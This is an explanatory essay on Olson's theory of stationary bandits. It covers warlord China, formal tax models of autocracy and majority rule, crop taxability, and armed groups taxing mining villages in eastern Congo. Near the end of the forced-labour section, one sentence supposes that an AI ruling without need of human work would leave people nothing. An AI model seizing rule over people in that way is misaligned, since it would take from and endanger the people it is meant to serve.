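# Stationary Bandits: When Groups That Live by Plunder Become States

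## The move from raiding to ruling

A stationary bandit is an armed group that stops raiding, holds a territory and lives by taxing the people in it. The term comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that government over any population larger than a tribe normally starts when the people with the greatest capacity for violence find that they can take more from a population by governing it than by robbing it. On his account, early kings were thieves who had settled down, and they did good for their subjects only because they profited from it.

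Many political philosophers have instead based government on an agreement among the governed, and the two accounts still compete. The dispute is partly about how states began and partly about incentives: when someone who lives by plunder has a reason to protect the people he plunders, how strong that reason is, and what makes it fail.

### Feng Yuxiang and White Wolf

Olson came to the idea while reading James Sheridan's 1966 biography of Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese general. After the last imperial dynasty fell in 1912, the central government lost control of much of China, and from about 1916 to 1930 army commanders known as warlords ruled parts of it. They taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the proceeds. Feng stood out for using his army against bandits, including a large mobile force led by a man called White Wolf, and most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to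 the bandits. Their preference seems odd at first, because a warlord has no better right to people's money than a bandit does and takes it year after year instead of once.

Raiders can gain by becoming rulers because people produce more when they expect to keep some of it. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, so he has no stake in what his victims produce later. Farmers who know another band may arrive next month have little reason to grow or save anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit monopolizes theft in one territory and steals through regular taxes. These taxes still rest on threats, but they take a predictable share and leave the rest. A farmer who pays them and fears no other thief can profit from clearing a new field, and the ruler's share of the bigger harvest can exceed anything he would get by raiding a poor countryside.

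For the same reason, the ruler has a motive to forbid the killing and maiming of taxpayers and to pay for public goods, such as order or a road, which are available to everyone in an area whether or not they paid. How much he provides depends on the tax rate that suits him and on his time horizon, or how far ahead he counts gains and losses. If he expects to lose the territory soon, he has less reason to pay for improvements, because he won't be there to tax later harvests.

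The example is historically wrong. Yu, Chen and Lai (2017), in *The Demand and Supply of Protection*, went back to Sheridan and to Feng's autobiography and found that the fighting against White Wolf took place in 1914, years before Feng was a warlord. Feng was then an officer under another general's command, and he recalled one battle in which his troops fired 200,000 rounds and inflicted 200 casualties. He did fight other bandits as a warlord, but he seldom stayed anywhere long enough to tax it properly. In 1921, he was stationed at Xinyang without a local office that would have given him revenue, and he had trouble feeding his men. He had them stop a train carrying government money and took the money.

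White Wolf (Bai Lang) fits his role no better. The *Stratford Evening Post*'s *White Wolf* (1914), a lurid press dispatch from Peking, describes him operating in two different ways. Around his mountain base, peasants and townspeople gave up trying to catch him and agreed to pay regular sums for immunity, which they found more profitable than paying taxes to a government that failed to protect them. When he later marched east, his men sacked one city after another and killed over a thousand people within a few hours at Kuangchow. The China Project's *White Wolf* recounts his admirers' stories that he gave stolen grain to the hungry and ordered his men to spare labourers and artisans.

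White Wolf, the supposed roving bandit, therefore collected something like a tax, while Feng robbed a train despite being cast as the settled ruler. This does not undermine Olson's logic, which concerns incentives and does not depend on Feng. White Wolf's career even supports it a little, because he took regular payments where he lived and burned towns he was passing through (though he may also have had friends and kin near home, which would explain the difference without any calculation about revenue). But the correction removes the evidence that people in this case preferred a permanent taxer to a passing thief. Feng was popular, but Yu and colleagues attribute that largely to his discipline and moral reputation. Zhang Zuolin in Manchuria and Yan Xishan in Shanxi, whom they name as warlords who did mostly stay put, would have been better examples. Manchuria industrialized rapidly for a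 time under Zhang, though historians tend to judge the warlords' overall economic effect as negative.

### Why large populations do not agree their way to order

Nearly everyone gains from peace, but Olson thought that only small groups can cooperate to create it. Large ones cannot, he argued, because each person bears the full burden of what he contributes and receives only a share of the benefit.

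Whether a farmer gains by standing guard depends strongly on the size of the community. Suppose that a farmer who spends a day on guard loses one day's output but prevents thefts worth a hundred days' output, spread evenly over the community. In a band of fifty people, his own share of the benefit is two days' output, so he gains even if nobody else stands guard. In a population of a million, his share is one ten-thousandth of a day's output. Guarding still saves the community a hundred times what the guard gives up, but any farmer who does it ends up worse off. In general, a person who gives up *c* to produce a total benefit *B*, shared equally among *n* people, gains only if *B*/*n* is greater than *c*, whereas the group gains whenever *B* is greater than *c*.

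Small groups also cooperate more easily because each family can see whether the others are doing their part and help only if they do. Olson cites anthropologists' observations of hunting and gathering bands, which typically number 50 to 100 people including children, make important decisions by consensus, and often have no chief. Conquest brings little gain among such bands, since a captive produces too little beyond his own food to be worth guarding. Farming increased both output and population, which created a surplus worth seizing and groups too large to organize themselves.

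He adds that no one has ever found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its individual members. This doesn't rule out agreements among a few leaders, who can reach a bargain that a million subjects could not. He describes the English settlement of 1689 as a bargain among the leaders of a handful of groups, none of which could defeat the rest. The difficulty of getting large numbers of people to act together also explains why subjects put up with a ruler they would be better off without, since whoever starts the revolt takes the whole risk.

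It also explains why a small gang can master a large population. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, had already observed in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of his *Leviathan*, that people divided in opinion are easily subdued "by a very few that agree together". How the few come to agree still needs explaining. Wallis and North (2010), in *Defining the State*, point out that one person cannot hold a group together by threats alone, because that person is vulnerable while asleep. In their account, shared interests hold the group together, because its members get privileges that depend on the coalition lasting.

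Olson says little about this step. He starts with a leader who already has a band. The omission is easy to miss in the Chinese case because the warlords did not build their forces from nothing. As Yu and colleagues stress, the typical northern warlord had been a general in the imperial army, and Feng rose through its ranks. His career shows what happens to pieces of a state after it breaks up, not how the first states arose.

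### Robbery, consent and the state

People have long suspected that rulers are successful robbers. In the early fifth century Augustine retold the story of a pirate captured by Alexander the Great. The pirate said that people called him a robber because he had one small ship, and called Alexander an emperor because he had a great fleet. Augustine used the story to argue that kingdoms without justice are large robberies. The fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun observed that dynasties begin by collecting large revenues from low taxes and end by collecting small revenues from high ones. Olson credits him with sensing that raising the tax rate beyond some point reduces revenue. In the 1950s Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice, analysed protection as a business in which governments could charge their customers far more than the protection cost to produce. The sociologist Charles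 Tilly drew on Lane's work when he compared the making of European states to a protection racket, in which people pay for protection against a danger that the protector partly creates.

Most social scientists start from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) held that a state exists where a group successfully claims to be the only rightful user of force in a particular territory. Force is rightful in this sense if people consider it so, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or belief in the law. A stationary bandit can monopolize theft while everyone around him regards him as a thief, so he does not meet Weber's definition until his subjects come to think that he has a right to rule. Weber was also defining the modern state, and Wallis and North note that in many societies no group has any kind of monopoly on violence.

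The social contract theorists set out to explain how a ruler could have such a right. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes held that people living without a common power would make war on one another, and that they could escape this by agreeing to submit to one man or assembly. He also held that a victor could gain sovereign power by sparing his enemies' lives on condition that they obey, although he is often set against theories of conquest. John Locke disagreed. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he argued that only the consent of the people can found a government, and that conquest no more sets one up than demolishing a house builds a new one in its place. He knew that history was full of conquests, but he thought people were wrong to treat them as the origin of governments.

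Olson and Locke conflict less than they appear to, because they answer different questions. Olson explains how order could arise among people who never agreed to it, and why their rulers took so much from them. Locke explains what would give a ruler a claim on anyone's obedience. Olson's theory doesn't cover this, since a bandit who taxes at the rate that suits him best has no obligations to his subjects, nor they to him. The Scottish philosopher David Hume considered both questions in *Of the Original Contract*. He granted that the very first chieftains must have ruled by consent, since no man is strong enough to subdue a multitude alone, but wrote that almost all the governments on record began in conquest or usurpation. He still thought consent the best foundation a government could have, though a rare one. Usually, people obeyed a usurper's family out of fear, then out of habit, and eventually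 came to regard its long possession of power as a right. That is a plausible account of how a monopoly of theft could become a state in Weber's sense.

Yu and colleagues argue that consent helps create governments. In their account, people choose among protectors as customers choose among firms, and the protector who attracts the most commitment wins. Their evidence includes the villagers who welcomed Feng, the young men who joined him, and the warlord Wu Peifu's demand in 1922 that Feng pay him 800,000 yuan at once and 200,000 a month thereafter. This evidence is weak on the question of consent. Wu's demand, which Feng refused, was part of a negotiation between two men with armies, and the story of the welcoming village comes from Feng's own memoirs. It seems fair to conclude that armed leaders bargained with each other constantly and that ordinary people could sometimes help one side by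 enlisting, but not that people chose their government.

### Four outcomes that people run together

Saying that a bandit group "became a state" can mean that it stayed in one place, provided public goods there, accepted limits on its own power (such as a court that could rule against it), or gained recognition from other states as a state or as a state's government. Olson's theory links the first two: a ruler who stays has a reason to provide public goods because they raise tax revenue. But even then, a group can stay without providing them.

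Staying in one place does not always give armed men a reason to protect trade. The Spectator's *In Central China* (1914) describes a garrison of unpaid government soldiers in Xi'an who seized every mule they could find, until no caravan would enter and the trade moved to another town. Each soldier was taking for himself, and none stood to collect a share of the trade they were driving off, so they had the same incentives as roving bandits. The correspondent was sure that White Wolf, if he took the city, would make it the capital of a separate kingdom. He never did, and according to The China Project he turned down his advisers' proposal that he proclaim himself emperor. By the end of that summer his army had splintered and he was dead.

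Even a secure monopolist may do terrible harm. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizer, and cites Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who did not fit. Olson had already answered part of this objection by noting that dictators, including the Soviet Union's, spend enormous sums on armies, prestige and conquest. That accounts for a ruler who wants revenue and spends it badly, but the theory predicts very little about one who cares more about remaking his subjects than about what they produce.

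An army on the move can also provide public goods. Feng's troops suppressed bandits and had a reputation for leaving civilians alone, though they never settled anywhere for long. A ruler can also supply order without accepting limits on power. On Olson's reading, autocrats did so for most of recorded history and could overrule any judge. Pirate crews of the early eighteenth century did limit their leaders' power, but they went on plundering. The economist Peter Leeson has described how they elected their captains and could depose them, which protected the crew but not the people they robbed.

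Foreign powers can recognize a government that controls very little. Through most of the warlord years, they dealt with the government in Peking as the government of China. According to Yu and colleagues, it lived on whatever taxes the warlords had not kept for themselves, customs duties that foreign powers collected, and foreign loans. When it dismissed Feng in 1918, his 9,500 soldiers swore to fight for him alone, and the government withdrew the order.

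## Why a secure ruler limits theft and pays for public goods

Olson traced his interest in dictators' incentives to a villager in southern Italy, whom the political scientist Edward Banfield quoted in a 1958 book. The villager thought monarchy was the best kind of government because a king owns his country and will look after it as a homeowner looks after the wiring. Olson partly agreed, because a ruler who takes a share of everything people produce gets richer when they do. Olson calls this an encompassing interest, a stake in a society's total income large enough that the holder gains from making the society richer. But a king is more like the owner of all the country's houses, land and labor, and he can charge a monopolist's price for their use.

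Olson made this argument in 1993 without mathematics. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved mathematically that an autocrat who can hold a territory gains by limiting his taxes and paying for public goods, and that a ruling majority with its own earnings takes less than he does.

### The ruler's two decisions

In the model, a ruler decides what share of income to take in tax, *t*, and how much to spend on public goods, *G*. Order, roads and courts make people more productive, so potential output, *Y*(*G*), rises with *G*, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Taxes work the other way. People who keep less of what they make will work and invest less, so at tax rate *t* they produce only a fraction, *r*(*t*), of what they could. Actual output is *r*(*t*)·*Y*(*G*). The ruler collects the share *t* of it, pays for the public goods and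 keeps the rest, which he wants to make as large as possible:

*t*·*r*(*t*)·*Y*(*G*) − *G*

Since *Y*(*G*) simply multiplies *t*·*r*(*t*), he does best with the tax rate that makes *t*·*r*(*t*) largest, whatever he spends on public goods. A tax of zero brings in nothing, and so does a tax so heavy that nobody produces anything, so the best rate lies somewhere in between. He raises *t* until

*r*(*t*) + *t*·*r*′(*t*) = 0

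where *r*′(*t*), a negative number, is the rate at which *r* changes as *t* rises. The first term is his gain from taking a little more of what people produce, and the second is his loss because they produce less. Past this point a higher rate brings in less revenue. He has no reason to stop before it.

The ruler spends on public goods until the last unit he spends brings back one unit in tax. One more unit of *G* raises output by *r*(*t*)·*Y*′(*G*), and he gets the share *t* of that, so he stops when *t*·*r*(*t*)·*Y*′(*G*) = 1. At that point, the last unit raises output by 1/*t*, the reciprocal of his share. Olson calls this the reciprocal rule. A ruler who takes a third of any increase in income stops when the last ton of grain he spends adds three tons to the harvest, because he gets only one of the three. He would not build a road that took one ton of grain to build and added two to the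 harvest, even though society as a whole would gain from it.

These results depend on large simplifications. They assume that the ruler knows exactly how people will respond to his taxes, that his power costs nothing to maintain and never ends, and that no rival offers his subjects protection at a lower price.

### An illustration in numbers

Suppose that in a hypothetical country, potential output is 20√*G* tons of grain when the ruler spends *G* tons on public goods. People could harvest 20 tons if he spends one ton, and 40 if he spends four. Suppose also that people taxed at rate *t* produce the fraction 1 − *t* of potential output.

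The autocrat's revenue is *t*(1 − *t*)·20√*G*. The product *t*(1 − *t*) is largest at *t* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so his revenue is 5√*G*. He then chooses *G* to maximize 5√*G* − *G*, which gives √*G* = 2.5 and *G* = 6.25. Potential output is 50 tons, but the tax halves it to 25. He collects 12.5 tons, spends 6.25 on public goods and nets 6.25, and his subjects keep 12.5.

Roving bandits spend nothing on order, which in the example reduces the harvest to zero and leaves them nothing to steal. The zero comes from the formula, since in reality people who live among raiders still grow something, if only what they can hide. But it shows how both sides can gain from the change: the subjects go from almost nothing to 12.5 tons, and the bandit from almost nothing to 6.25 tons every year. (If he expected to lose the territory straight after the harvest, he would do better to seize all 25.)

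McGuire's standard of comparison in *Failures in Governance* (2001) is a government that wants to maximize its subjects' income and taxes them only to pay for public goods. In this example, its budget balances when *G* = *t*(1 − *t*)·20√*G*, so √*G* = 20*t*(1 − *t*). The subjects' income after tax is then 400*t*(1 − *t*)³, which is largest at *t* = 1/4. At that rate, the government spends about 14.1 tons on public goods, output is 56.25 tons, and people keep about 42.2 tons, more than three times what the autocrat leaves them.

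The subjects' best tax rate is lower than the autocrat's for a reason that does not depend on these numbers. Azfar and McGuire (2001) point out in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that a slight cut from the rate that yields the most revenue costs the treasury almost nothing and leads people to produce more. The autocrat doesn't benefit from the extra output, since his revenue barely changes, but his subjects do because they keep part of it.

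Even this government provides far fewer public goods than it would if taxes did not discourage people from producing. It would then keep spending until the last ton spent added just one ton to the harvest, which in the example means 100 tons of public goods and a harvest of 200. But each ton it raises through an income tax also reduces output, so it stops when the last ton spent still adds two. McGuire concludes that where people can easily evade taxes, raising revenue does more damage, so even an ideal government has less reason to provide public goods.

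An autocrat's subjects cannot make up the shortfall in public goods by taxing themselves. Azfar and McGuire consider a dictator who lets a province elect its own government, with full power to tax and spend. Each extra ton that the province raised in tax would buy public goods that added two tons to the harvest, but the higher tax would discourage two tons of production. The harvest would stay the same and people would be a ton poorer, so a provincial government that cared about them would not levy the extra tax. Azfar and McGuire apply this result to some policy makers' proposals to give local power to minorities whom a central government was exploiting. In their model, the minorities would gain nothing from local power unless the central government also took less.

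### Why a majority takes less than an autocrat

McGuire and Olson describe a government by the fraction of market income that its ruling group earns, *F*. The group gets its own earnings plus the tax on everyone else's, so its share of total output is

*S* = *F* + (1 − *F*)*t*

Members of a ruling majority pay the tax too, but that money comes back to them. An autocrat earns nothing in the market, so his *F* is zero and his share is the tax rate. When a tax shrinks the economy, a majority loses both revenue and some of its own earnings. At the autocrat's tax rate, a majority would gain by cutting the tax, because revenue would hardly change and its members would earn more.

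With the same illustrative formulas as before, and amounts in tons of grain, three kinds of ruler would choose the following:

| Who governs | Tax rate | Spending on public goods | Output | Earnings after tax, all people | Surplus for the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat with no market income | 50% | 6.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| A group that earns a fifth of market income | 37.5% | 9.8 | 39.1 | 24.4 | 4.9 |
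| A group that earns a third or more | 25% | 14.1 | 56.25 | 42.2 | 0 |

In this example, a ruling group that earns at least a third of the income taxes only enough to pay for the public goods. It could still rob everyone else, but a higher tax would cost its members more in lost earnings than it brought them. McGuire and Olson call such a group a super-encompassing interest. It chooses the same policy as a government of the whole population would, and so treats people without power as well as it treats its own members. Other formulas would give a threshold different from one third.

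Olson saw this as part of the economic case for democracy. Woodruff (2001), reviewing Olson's last book, *Power and Prosperity*, objects that nothing in the argument requires the ruling group to be a majority. Only its share of income matters, so in a very unequal country a handful of oligarchs could be super-encompassing. He adds that autocrats often have market income, since despots' families are notorious for owning businesses. His logic seems right. In the example, a dictator whose clan earned a third of the country's income would tax as lightly as an ideal government. If real clans behave worse, one likely reason is that rulers in the model pay the same tax as everyone else. A clan that exempts its own firms, or gives them monopolies, has less to lose from taxing other people heavily.

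Olson was wary of claiming too much for democracies. He estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. By the reciprocal rule, such a lobby has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what its clients gain. A democracy controlled by such lobbies could redistribute more than a dictatorship, though it would spread the proceeds among more people.

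A simple comparison of countries also counts against the prediction that democracies tax less. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado compared 162 countries and found that the more democratic ones had larger public sectors. His estimates implied that, in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 percent of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5 percent. He found the same pattern in tax burdens. Within the model, more public goods cannot explain the gap, because the ideal government in the example provides more than twice as many as the autocrat at a lower tax rate.

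Olson's defenders could say that official budgets miss much of what autocrats take, such as through state-owned firms, and that many autocrats lack the officials to collect as much as they would like. Lobbies and voters may also have pushed democratic spending far above what a super-encompassing majority would choose. A correlation across countries cannot separate these explanations. The problem is probably in the assumptions about real governments, since the mathematics holds up in other settings. Kammas and Sarantides (2019), in *Do dictatorships redistribute more?*, built a model in which households save and the economy grows, and a ruler with a larger stake in his citizens' consumption again set lower taxes and spent a larger share of them on productive services. On present evidence, it seems much safer to claim that an autocrat has a reason to stop raising taxes at some point than that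 he sets them higher than a democracy would.

### The rancher and his cattle

Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state", even for dictatorships. He compared a stationary bandit to a rancher, who protects his cattle and gives them water, rather than to a wolf that hunts elk. He meant this in the bandit's favour, and subjects do fare better under such a ruler than under anarchy. But a rancher looks after cattle for what they yield. Similarly, the ruler's formula contains no term for his subjects' welfare, and he leaves them 12.5 tons only because they would produce less if he took more. He gains from keeping taxpayers alive, but he has no reason to feed someone too old or ill to produce anything, unless neglecting them would make the others work less.

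The comparison with a rancher and his cattle fails in an important way because people, unlike cattle, can respond to a tax by working less. Only this response limits the tax rate, so a ruler who could force people to work regardless of their reward would have much less reason to leave them anything.

McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, considers a related case in which each person owes the ruler a fixed sum, however much they produce. People keep everything they make beyond that sum, so the tax does not discourage extra work, and the ruler can raise it until his subjects would overthrow him if they were any worse off. In the grain example, he would spend 100 tons on public goods and get a harvest of 200. He could then keep the remaining 100, less whatever he had to leave his subjects to prevent a revolt.

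McGuire also allows people to choose how much they work, which the 1996 model did not. Subjects who owe the ruler a large fixed sum are poorer, so they normally work more than they would under a government of their own. Their extra work makes public goods more productive, and the ruler provides more of them. This can also happen under an ordinary income tax if people work longer as they get poorer. So a country with more roads and a bigger harvest than its neighbour may have the more exploitative government.

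Stalin's Soviet Union came close to this. As Woodruff summarizes Olson's account, the state owned all industry, paid workers by the piece and charged high prices for necessities. A worker's first hours thus went largely to the state, but he kept more of what he earned after that. Olson held that this hidden tax let Stalinist regimes take a larger share of output for their own purposes than any other regimes had.

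Forced labour is harder to fit into the model, where people always choose how much to produce. The best reply on Olson's behalf is that force has costs too, because the ruler has to feed guards and a forced labourer has little reason to work carefully or to improve land he will never own. A ruler who cares only about revenue would then use forced labour where an overseer can easily see how hard someone is working, as in a quarry, and taxes where he cannot. The claim that rulers follow their revenue would still hold, but it would mean that they leave people free to work for themselves only where this brings in more revenue than force. A ruler that could do without human work altogether, as an AI might, would have even less reason to leave people anything.

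### Rulers who want something other than revenue

Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing personal power, as Cowen suggested on Marginal Revolution, but power costs money. A ruler who wants a bigger army needs revenue as much as one who wants a bigger palace. He has already set taxes at the rate that yields the most, so wanting revenue more badly gives him no reason to raise them. In the example, the subjects keep 12.5 tons whatever he does with his 6.25. Olson believed that the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman emperors all took as much as they could for their own political and military purposes, though he gives no tax figures. Stalin's wage system also fits this argument well, because it extracted resources for an ambition unrelated to his subjects' comfort.

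The reply does not work for a ruler who destroys things he could tax in pursuit of other aims. If he starves productive farmers to break their resistance, or kills engineers because he suspects them of disloyalty, he gives up revenue for something he values more. A defender of the model could add that aim to what the ruler is assumed to want, but would need independent evidence of how much the ruler valued it. Without that evidence, the model could be made to fit any atrocity and would no longer predict anything about him. War raises a similar problem. Money spent on conquest comes out of the ruler's surplus and need not hurt his subjects further, but a war does hurt them if it takes men from the fields or brings an enemy onto their land.

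Cowen also suggested that a settled ruler may oppose liberalization more fiercely than a roving bandit would, because he has more to lose and a wealthier and freer society might overthrow him. The McGuire and Olson model leaves out this danger, since it assumes that nothing the ruler does affects his hold on power. Fear of revolt could also help the ruler's subjects. In a textbook model in CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor*, a selfish government that taxes too heavily strengthens its opponents and can expect a shorter time in office, so it has a reason to tax more lightly. The same ruler might keep taxes low to avoid a revolt and also refuse to pay for schools or allow independent courts, even if they would raise his revenue.

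### Public goods that mainly serve the ruler

A fortress can protect a town from raiders and also help a ruler control it. In the model, the fortress counts as a public good to the extent that it raises taxable output by letting people farm in safety, and the rest of its cost counts as the ruler's own consumption. This accounting is reasonable, but it treats public goods as a single quantity that benefits everyone equally.

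In his 2001 paper, McGuire considers rulers who can favour their own part of the economy through both taxes and public goods, such as a home country over its colony or one ethnic group over another. The reciprocal rule suggests how they would divide their spending. Suppose a ruling group earns all the income in its home region and takes half the income of a conquered province. At home it gains the whole of any increase in output, so it spends until the last ton it spends adds one ton to output. In the province it gains only half, so it stops when the last ton adds two.

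The province still gets something, and Azfar and McGuire mention Suharto of Indonesia as a dictator who invested in his economy, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal. But such a ruler will choose projects by how much they add to his revenue, so he may build a road from a mine to a port before a clinic that would do more good. If he can collect only a tenth of what a district produces, he will reject any project there that raises output by less than ten times its cost, and he will spend nothing on a district he cannot tax.

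## The kinds of wealth that lead armed groups to settle and tax

Armed groups gain most from settling where people produce something valuable that is hard to hide or move. If farmers or miners can hide their output or carry it away unseen, armed men who settle among them will collect little tax, even if the district produces a great deal.

### Grain and tubers

Olson thought that kings appeared after farming because farming created a surplus worth seizing. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that the kind of crop mattered more than the size of the harvest. Cereals such as wheat ripen all at once, so farmers have to harvest them within a few weeks and store the grain for the rest of the year. A tax collector who comes after the harvest can see the grain, measure it and take a share, which will keep in his own storehouse. Farmers can leave cassava, a tropical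 root, in the ground for months and dig it up as they need it, so a collector would have to find the roots and dig them up. Cassava is also heavy, and it rots soon after it is dug up, so he could not store his share for long.

They also doubt that a bigger harvest would have left much to seize. In a poor farming society, more food usually meant more children, and the extra people ate the extra food. A ruler could still tax farmers who grew grain, because he could take it before they ate it.

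Rulers may order people to plant crops that can be taxed, so finding more hierarchy in grain-growing societies would not be enough to show that grain caused it. Mayshar and colleagues therefore predicted which crops people grew from how much more food their land could yield under cereals than under roots and tubers, which depends on soil and climate. One of their measures of hierarchy comes from the anthropologist George Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas*, a catalogue of preindustrial societies that records how many levels of authority stood above the local community. They found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, while higher land productivity alone had no similar effect. Societies that lived on roots and tubers had about as little hierarchy as societies that did not farm. Mayshar calls land that suits tubers "a curse of plenty" in the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on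 the origin of civilisation* (2022).

This evidence is indirect, though. Much of the land that suits tubers is in the humid tropics, where disease and poor transport may also have hindered states, and statistical controls cannot exclude every such difference. A count of levels of authority also does not measure how the people at the top got there, so a chief who stored grain for his village against famine would score the same as a robber who taxed it.

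### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

States produce most of the records that historians use, so there are usually few from before a state existed. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) got around this by studying the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas within living memory. Ten surveyors spent about a week in each of 239 villages in the provinces of North and South Kivu. They trained local "history specialists", elders and people from the mining trade, to work out who had controlled the village and its mines in every year since 1995, what those groups had taxed, and whether they had protected anyone. The surveyors also interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households in private, and at the end of the week they went over any conflicts between the two accounts with the specialists. The resulting histories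 cover the villages and their 411 mining sites, which are on average ten hours' walk away.

Two changes in world prices made the histories useful. In 2000, Sony announced a Christmas release for the PlayStation 2, whose parts required coltan, a heavy ore that miners in eastern Congo dig by hand. Processing firms rushed to buy it, and the price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose later and for longer, especially after 2006, as investors looked for safe investments. By 2012, gold cost up to six times as much as before the rise.

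Coltan is much easier to tax than gold. A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry the ore out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. Armed men can block the path, look into the sacks and take a share. A gold miner finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams in a day, which he can hide by swallowing and later sell in town.

A simplified version of Sánchez de la Sierra's model shows why a price rise affects them differently. Suppose that a miner would dig 20 kilograms a day if nobody taxed him, and that at tax rate *t* he digs only 20(1 − *t*). He also hides *st* kilograms, where *s* is large if hiding is cheap. The armed group then collects

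*t*·[20(1 − *t*) − *st*]

which is largest at *t* = 10/(20 + *s*). If miners cannot hide anything, *s* is zero, the best tax rate is one half, and the group collects 5 kilograms from each miner. If *s* is 60, the best rate falls to one eighth. The miner then digs 17.5 kilograms and hides 7.5, and the group gets an eighth of the remaining 10, or 1.25 kilograms.

Holding a mine costs money whatever the ore is worth. Suppose it costs the group $10 a day for each miner. At a price of $1 a kilogram, neither mine is worth holding. At $6, the group would collect $30 from each miner who can't hide his output and only $7.50 from each one who can, so it would settle at the first mine and leave the second alone. (This ignores the extra digging that a higher price would encourage.)

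Gold dust is easier to hide than people, so an armed group can do better by taxing people than by taxing the gold itself. It can charge miners for work permits. In the villages where the miners' families live, it can collect a head tax and tax market stalls and whatever else the gold pays for. These taxes take more work than a roadblock, because the group has to list the residents and track who has paid.

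### What happened when prices rose

The table gives Sánchez de la Sierra's estimates of how much the chance of each outcome changed, in percentage points, when the price of the local mineral rose to about 2.7 times its previous level (one unit on a logarithmic scale). He describes some of his figures as the effect of a doubling, but the effect of a doubling would be about 0.7 times as large. Estimates in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

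| Outcome | Coltan price | Gold price |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the village or its mines | +20 | (−6) |
| Customs tax on ore leaving the mine | +6 | (−4) |
| Entry fee to work at the mine | (+1) | (+4) |
| Stationary bandit at the mine | +7 | (+5) |
| Armed group guards the mine | +6 | (+5) |
| Stationary bandit in the village | (+4) | +12 |
| Armed group guards the village | (+2) | +15 |
| Tax on the village food market | −3 | +7 |
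| Tax administration in the village | −5 | +7 |
| Armed group's courts in the village | −5 | (+6) |

A price rise as large as the one in 2000, from $90 to $590, would make a stationary bandit at a coltan mine about 13 percentage points more likely. The effect was concentrated at mines near an airstrip. This supports the theory, because the roads are so bad that traders fly coltan out, and a high world price adds little to the value of a mine that can't ship its ore. The effect of the gold price was as strong far from airstrips as near them.

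The rise in the coltan price also made armed groups less likely to run a tax office or courts in the villages. Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that a group has a limited number of men, so it stops administering villages when a roadblock at the mine brings in more. In contrast, the groups that taxed gold villages built more administration.

At the mines, the minerals differ less than his summary suggests. The gold price had an estimated effect of 5 points on stationary bandits there, against 7 for coltan, and both estimates are uncertain enough that the effects could be equal. Armed groups do guard some gold mines, and eNCA's *DR Congo militias profit from war against M23 guerrillas* (2026) describes teenagers with Kalashnikovs at one of them. The evidence for a contrast is stronger in the villages, where armed groups moved in and set up taxes as the gold price rose.

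The gold result seems to conflict with the argument about tubers. People can hide both gold and cassava, but gold led armed groups to build tax offices, while cassava supposedly kept states from forming. This is probably because a family can eat its own cassava, but a miner has to sell his gold, and his family spends the money on food, beer and other things that a tax collector can find. A group can therefore tax wealth it never sees at the source, if people spend it nearby on things the group can see. Groups that tax are still tempted to plunder. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues describe in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* how one rebel group went back to robbing the same people after a military operation in 2009 stopped it from collecting taxes.

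Settling was also violent. In 2000, the share of coltan districts that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points from the year before, compared with 25 points in gold districts. Olson's account begins after one bandit has won, but people in Congo first had to live through the fight for control.

### How far to trust the estimates

Armed groups can change local prices by closing a road or attacking a mine, so Sánchez de la Sierra used US prices to separate cause from effect. He compared places with and without the mineral in the same years, allowing for lasting differences between them. Congo produced less than 0.1 percent of the world's gold, too little to have much effect on the price. It supplied about 12 percent of the world's coltan in 2000, but that year's price jump came from demand for a games console and speculation by buyers, not from militias in Kivu.

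The histories rely on people in 2012 to 2015 dating events from memory, some as far back as 1995. The surveyors' estimates of local prices were so unreliable that they were left out of the main analysis. Random mistakes about dates would mostly make the effects look smaller than they were. It would be a more serious problem if villagers dated the arrival of armed men to the year of the coltan boom because they remembered that year best.

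The evidence also comes from very few price shocks, since the hundreds of villages in the sample all faced the same coltan jump and the same long rise in gold. Anything else that changed in the same years and affected gold villages more than others could be mistaken for an effect of the gold price. One such change was the new national army, which the government formed from 2003 out of groups that had just been fighting each other. The army was absent during the coltan boom but had spread across the region by the time gold rose, and its soldiers did much of the settling in gold villages. They might have chosen villages for reasons unrelated to how easily miners can hide gold. The growth of tax administration is less open to this doubt, because that result gets stronger when the army is excluded.

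### A militia's tax office

The Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé (NDC-R) shows how widely such a group can tax. Sánchez de la Sierra, who talked to members of many armed groups and read their paperwork, reports that in September 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators and 2,028 AK-47s. It controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults, about sixteen for each of its members.

The group's main tax was a monthly charge on every adult. To collect it, the group took a census in each village, enlisted the chiefs, audited payments and gave out tokens, much as the Belgian colonial government had done. It also sold mining permits, taxed minerals, collected tolls and took a weekly share of farmers' crops to feed its soldiers. Businesses paid 10 percent of their turnover, a rate the group chose to compete with the Congolese state's. It kept a monopoly on selling beer, liquor and cigarettes. An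 intelligence agency watched for enemies and for traders who had not yet paid.

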